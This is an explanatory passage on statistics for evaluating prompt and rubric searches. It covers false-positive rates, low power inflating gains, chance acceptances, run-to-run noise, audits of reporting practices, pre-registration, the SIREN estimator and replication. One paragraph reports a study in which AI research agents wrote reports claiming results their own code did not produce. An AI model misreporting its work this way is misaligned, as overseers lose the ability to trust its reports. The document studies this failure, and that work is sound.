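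Ioannidis adds a term for bias, u, which is the share of failed tests that people turn into positive findings anyway, for example by changing the metric. With u = 10%, the team accepts 37 helpful edits and about 130 useless ones, so the share of accepted edits that help falls from 40% to 22%. He also considers several teams testing the same idea, which is like running one search several times. If five independent tests examine each edit and one success is enough to accept it, the share falls from 40% to 29%. He expects the problem to be worst where methods are still experimental and researchers report only their best results, and gives artificial intelligence as an example.

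Goodman and Greenland (2007) agree that false claims are common but call Ioannidis's proof partly circular. They argue that his model greatly reduces how much evidence any study can provide, so the pessimistic conclusion follows largely from its assumptions. Ioannidis (2007) replied that his equations work with any significance level, and that most findings from small or non-randomized studies would probably be false even without bias.

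For specifications, a more important weakness is that Ioannidis's model treats every hypothesis as either true or false, a feature that *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* examines. Edits help or hurt by different amounts. The formula counts an edit that gains 0.1 points as true, although the gain is too small to matter, and treats an edit that loses 10 points the same as one that changes nothing. Hu and Tang's selection model allows for these differences, so it is better for predicting gains. Ioannidis's formula is still useful as a quick check on a list of accepted edits.

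### Why low power exaggerates gains

Statistical power still matters once a result is significant, though people often assume it doesn't. *The N-Pact Factor*, which examines sample sizes in psychology journals, explains that low-powered tests find fewer true effects but just as many false ones, so a larger share of their significant results are false. They also overestimate the true effects they find.

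In the earlier example, an edit has a true gain of 5 points. On 100 pairs, its measured gain has a standard error of about 4.4 points and must exceed 7.3 points for the edit to pass. The edit therefore passes only if chance adds more than 2 points to its measured gain. When it does pass, its measured gain averages 10.1 points, about twice its true gain.

Useless edits that pass have an average measured gain of about 9 points, so the size of a measured gain hardly helps to distinguish real improvement from luck. The 75 accepted edits in the example would have an average measured gain of 9.6 points and an average true gain of 2 points.

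The next table shows what more pairs would do, with the same true gain, disagreement rate and test level.

| Pairs | Power | Accepted edits that help | Average measured gain of helpful edits that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30% | 40% | 10.1 points |
| 400 | 73% | 62% | 6.0 points |
| 1,000 | 97% | 68% | 5.1 points |

Using more pairs nearly eliminates the exaggeration, but no more than 69% of the accepted edits can be helpful, because 45 useless edits pass however large the sample is. A stricter test level removes most of those. With 1,000 pairs and a 1% level, 91% of the accepted edits would help.

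Selective publication can exaggerate gains even when each team tests only one specification. A team that tests one new rubric on 100 held-out pairs gets an unbiased estimate of its gain, but if teams publish only significant gains, the published estimates will be too large on average.

### What a search can do that a psychology experiment can't

A team can rerun an optimizer overnight, which is easier than bringing back the same students to repeat a psychology experiment. The team can also measure how much apparent improvement the search produces when no real improvement is possible.

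Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, calculate how many useless edits such a search accepts by chance. Suppose every candidate is exactly as good as the starting version, their errors are independent, and the search accepts each new record score. Because the starting version also has a score, the first candidate sets a record with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/3, the third with probability 1/4, and so on. On average, the search accepts 2.9 useless edits from 25 proposals and 6.5 from 1,000, so several accepted edits are no evidence of progress. Real candidates have correlated errors, so a team should measure the number accepted by chance with its own optimizer, for example by shuffling the preference labels and repeating the search.

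A specification search can also measure how much scores vary between repeated tests of an unchanged system. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied language models trained on their own answers and put an untrained copy through the same evaluation. On 200 mathematics problems, the untrained model appeared to learn 6 and forget 9 between two tests. Most of this came from the server processing many requests together. In a separate check, sending the requests one at a time cut the number of changed verdicts from 16 to 4.

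One measurement of this baseline isn't enough. In one comparison of the untrained model with itself, using 128 attempts per problem, the model seemed to acquire 7 of 25 problems it hadn't solved before. It had answered each of the 7 correctly only once, so requiring two correct answers seemed to fix the statistic. But across 110 such comparisons, under the stricter rule, the model still seemed to acquire 5.8% of the problems it hadn't solved before. The rule had worked in the first comparison partly by luck, and a prompt can do well on a small dataset for the same reason.

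Another advantage is that an optimizer can log every candidate and score, whereas nobody has a record of the analyses a psychologist considered and dropped. But the log doesn't include what happened outside the program, such as an abandoned run or a change of judge model, and it helps only if somebody reads it. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, examined 800 research projects by AI agents and found reports that claimed results the agents' code didn't produce. An automated reviewer with access to the code, data and logs matched human experts' findings much better (kappa of 0.75) than a simpler one that saw only the transcript (0.53).

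Specification search is harder to replicate than psychology in one respect, because providers can change a model without notice and withdraw old versions, as Fang and colleagues warn. A team should record the exact model version and prompt, but in a few years it may still be unable to run the same judge.

### How often do studies use these checks?

Most studies don't apply these lessons. Chen and colleagues searched for papers on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems whose improvements help them improve further, and classified 90 that describe their own systems this way. Many of these systems edit prompts or the code around a model, while others train the model itself.

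| Practice | Share of the 90 studies |
|---|---|
| Test on tasks that played no part in any selection | 60% |
| Report uncertainty for the main result | 51% |
| Compare with a baseline given equal resources | 37% |
| Test the results of two or more full runs | 22% |
| Include a control such as shuffled feedback | 19% |

Another 73% reported a single run or didn't give the number of runs. Eleven of the studies reported their best checkpoint on the same benchmark they used for evaluation.

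The 60% figure is probably too high. A language model did most of the coding. A third reader settled 177 disagreements between the model and a human coder on a random sample, and sided with the human in 174. Among the 22 self-described systems in that sample, only 45% used tasks that played no part in selection, and 14% tested repeated runs. These percentages reflect what papers report, so a missing check doesn't mean a result is wrong.

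Hu and Tang cite a similar audit by Arce (2026) of 41 papers on self-improving agents. According to its title, most of the papers fail two or more evaluation traps. Outside AI, Bastani and colleagues looked at 55 *Management Science* papers that reported gains from data-driven decisions, and all but two relied on a method prone to the winner's curse.

### Pre-registration, sealed labels and full reporting

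Simmons and colleagues proposed disclosure rules that require researchers to decide in advance when they will stop collecting data, list every variable and condition, and report results with and without any exclusions. For a specification search, the equivalent is a dated plan that names the starting specification, judge model, metric, data split, number of runs, stopping rule, and the one comparison that will decide whether the search succeeded. The team can still explore other ideas if it labels them as exploratory.

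Such a plan can catch mistaken conclusions, like the decline in Hu and Tang's exploratory runs that their pre-registered runs didn't confirm. It should also include a target level of agreement, which Fang and colleagues advise setting in advance based on what the labels are for, such as comparing two groups reliably. In their example, four expert annotators had agreed at a level above 0.85, so Fang and colleagues expected about the same from a language model.

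A team that pre-registers its analysis can still look at its test set more than once. Someone outside the project can prevent this by keeping the labels and returning one score at the end. With preference data, a simpler safeguard is to collect the held-out labels only after freezing the specification, so the team can't tune the specification to them.

Reporting every run matters because a single run can give the wrong impression of the method. In Lumer and colleagues' three runs, the held-out gains were fairly stable, but the amount by which the validation score overstated them varied almost fivefold. The validation score was nearly right in the most accurate run, but more than half of the reported gain was false in the least accurate one. Xu and colleagues found that the number of problems a model forgot for each one it learned ranged from 0.55 to 1.53 across training runs of a single method,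 so a single run could show either a net gain or a net loss.

A team may still publish the best of its runs, but it should choose that run by its selection score, test it on held-out pairs, and report the other runs' results beside it.

### SIREN

Reporting every run helps show how good an optimizer's results are on average, which matters to a team that plans to use the optimizer regularly. A team that publishes a single rubric wants to know how good that rubric is, so it needs to test the rubric itself. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, May 2026) proposes SIREN, a method for assessing an optimizer's average results. SIREN starts after the search has finished and uses a separate pool of labelled examples.

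1. **Freeze.** Keep a shortlist of candidates from the search and make no further changes to it.
2. **Split.** Divide the pool at random into a scoring half and a held-out half.
3. **Weight.** Score the candidates on the first half and give each one a weight proportional to e^(score/τ), where a smaller τ favours the leaders more strongly.
4. **Evaluate.** Calculate the candidates' weighted average score on the held-out half.
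5. **Repeat.** Do this for ten random splits and average the results.

To get a confidence interval, SIREN randomly reweights the examples in the pool 2,000 times. Its formula includes each example's effect on the result through both the held-out scores and the weights.

The weights change smoothly because picking a single winner makes ordinary confidence intervals unreliable when two candidates are nearly tied. In simulations, 95% confidence intervals contained the right value as little as 89.8% of the time with a single winner, but at least 93.7% of the time with smooth weights.

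Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, with 11 models and four search budgets. They tuned prompts by random search or with DSPy. The table shows the average distance, in percentage points, between a reference value and the score reported by each of three methods. "Split and pick" chooses the best candidate on one half of the pool, scores it on the other half, and averages the scores over ten splits.

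| Subject and search method | Highest score in the pool | Split and pick | SIREN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | +3.06 | +2.25 | −0.01 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | +1.43 | +0.67 | −0.05 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +1.17 | +0.08 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | +0.08 | −0.20 |

SIREN looks almost perfect here when judged against the score of its own weighted rule. Zhang and colleagues say that the other methods' differences from that score therefore mix errors with differences between the rules. This matters a great deal because they set τ to 1 and scores lie between 0 and 1, so two candidates scoring 70% and 60% get weights of 52.5% and 47.5%. SIREN is close to measuring the average candidate on the shortlist, which the best candidate really should beat.

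Split and pick never scores a candidate on the examples used to select it, so most of its lead over the reference is probably real. The highest score in the pool is only 0.7 to 0.9 points above split and pick's score in all four rows, and that gap is a better estimate of the winner's curse in this experiment.

This distinction can reverse the decision whether to tune. Yi-1.5 scored 19.6% on mathematics with the default prompt. After a DSPy search with a budget of 1.5 million tokens, SIREN's estimate was 19.3%, which suggests that tuning did slight harm, while split and pick's was 21.1%, which suggests that it helped. SIREN's estimate is right for someone who will draw a prompt almost at random from the shortlist, but someone who will use the top scorer needs the split and pick estimate.

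SIREN's guarantee is also narrower than its goal. It assumes a large pool of independent examples and a fixed shortlist. Because the shortlist is fixed, the interval doesn't include how much the result would vary if the optimizer ran again and produced different candidates. To evaluate the whole procedure, a team still has to repeat the search, preferably with different selection pairs each time.

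### Replication with new labels

*Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) cites a survey of reported links between gene variants and common diseases. Only 6 of the 166 links studied at least three times held up consistently. The paper shows that replication greatly increases the chance that a positive finding is true.

The 75 accepted edits from the earlier example, of which 30 are helpful and 45 are useless, show why. If the team tests them again on another 100 fresh pairs, about 9 of the helpful edits and 2 of the useless ones pass, so the share that help rises from 40% to about 80%. But the second test also rejects about 21 helpful edits. With 400 fresh pairs, about 22 of the 30 helpful edits would pass, and 91% of the edits that passed would be helpful.

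The team should therefore make a replication larger than the original test, and shouldn't base the sample size on the original gain. A measured gain of 10 points suggests that 150 pairs are enough for 80% power in a two-sided test, but if the true gain is 5 points, as in the example, 150 pairs will detect it only about 28% of the time. The team would then probably conclude that a real improvement had failed to replicate. Detecting a 5-point gain with 80% power takes about 620 pairs.

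Some of the new labels should come from the original annotators. If they all came from new people, a failed replication could mean either that the first result was luck or that the new annotators have different tastes.
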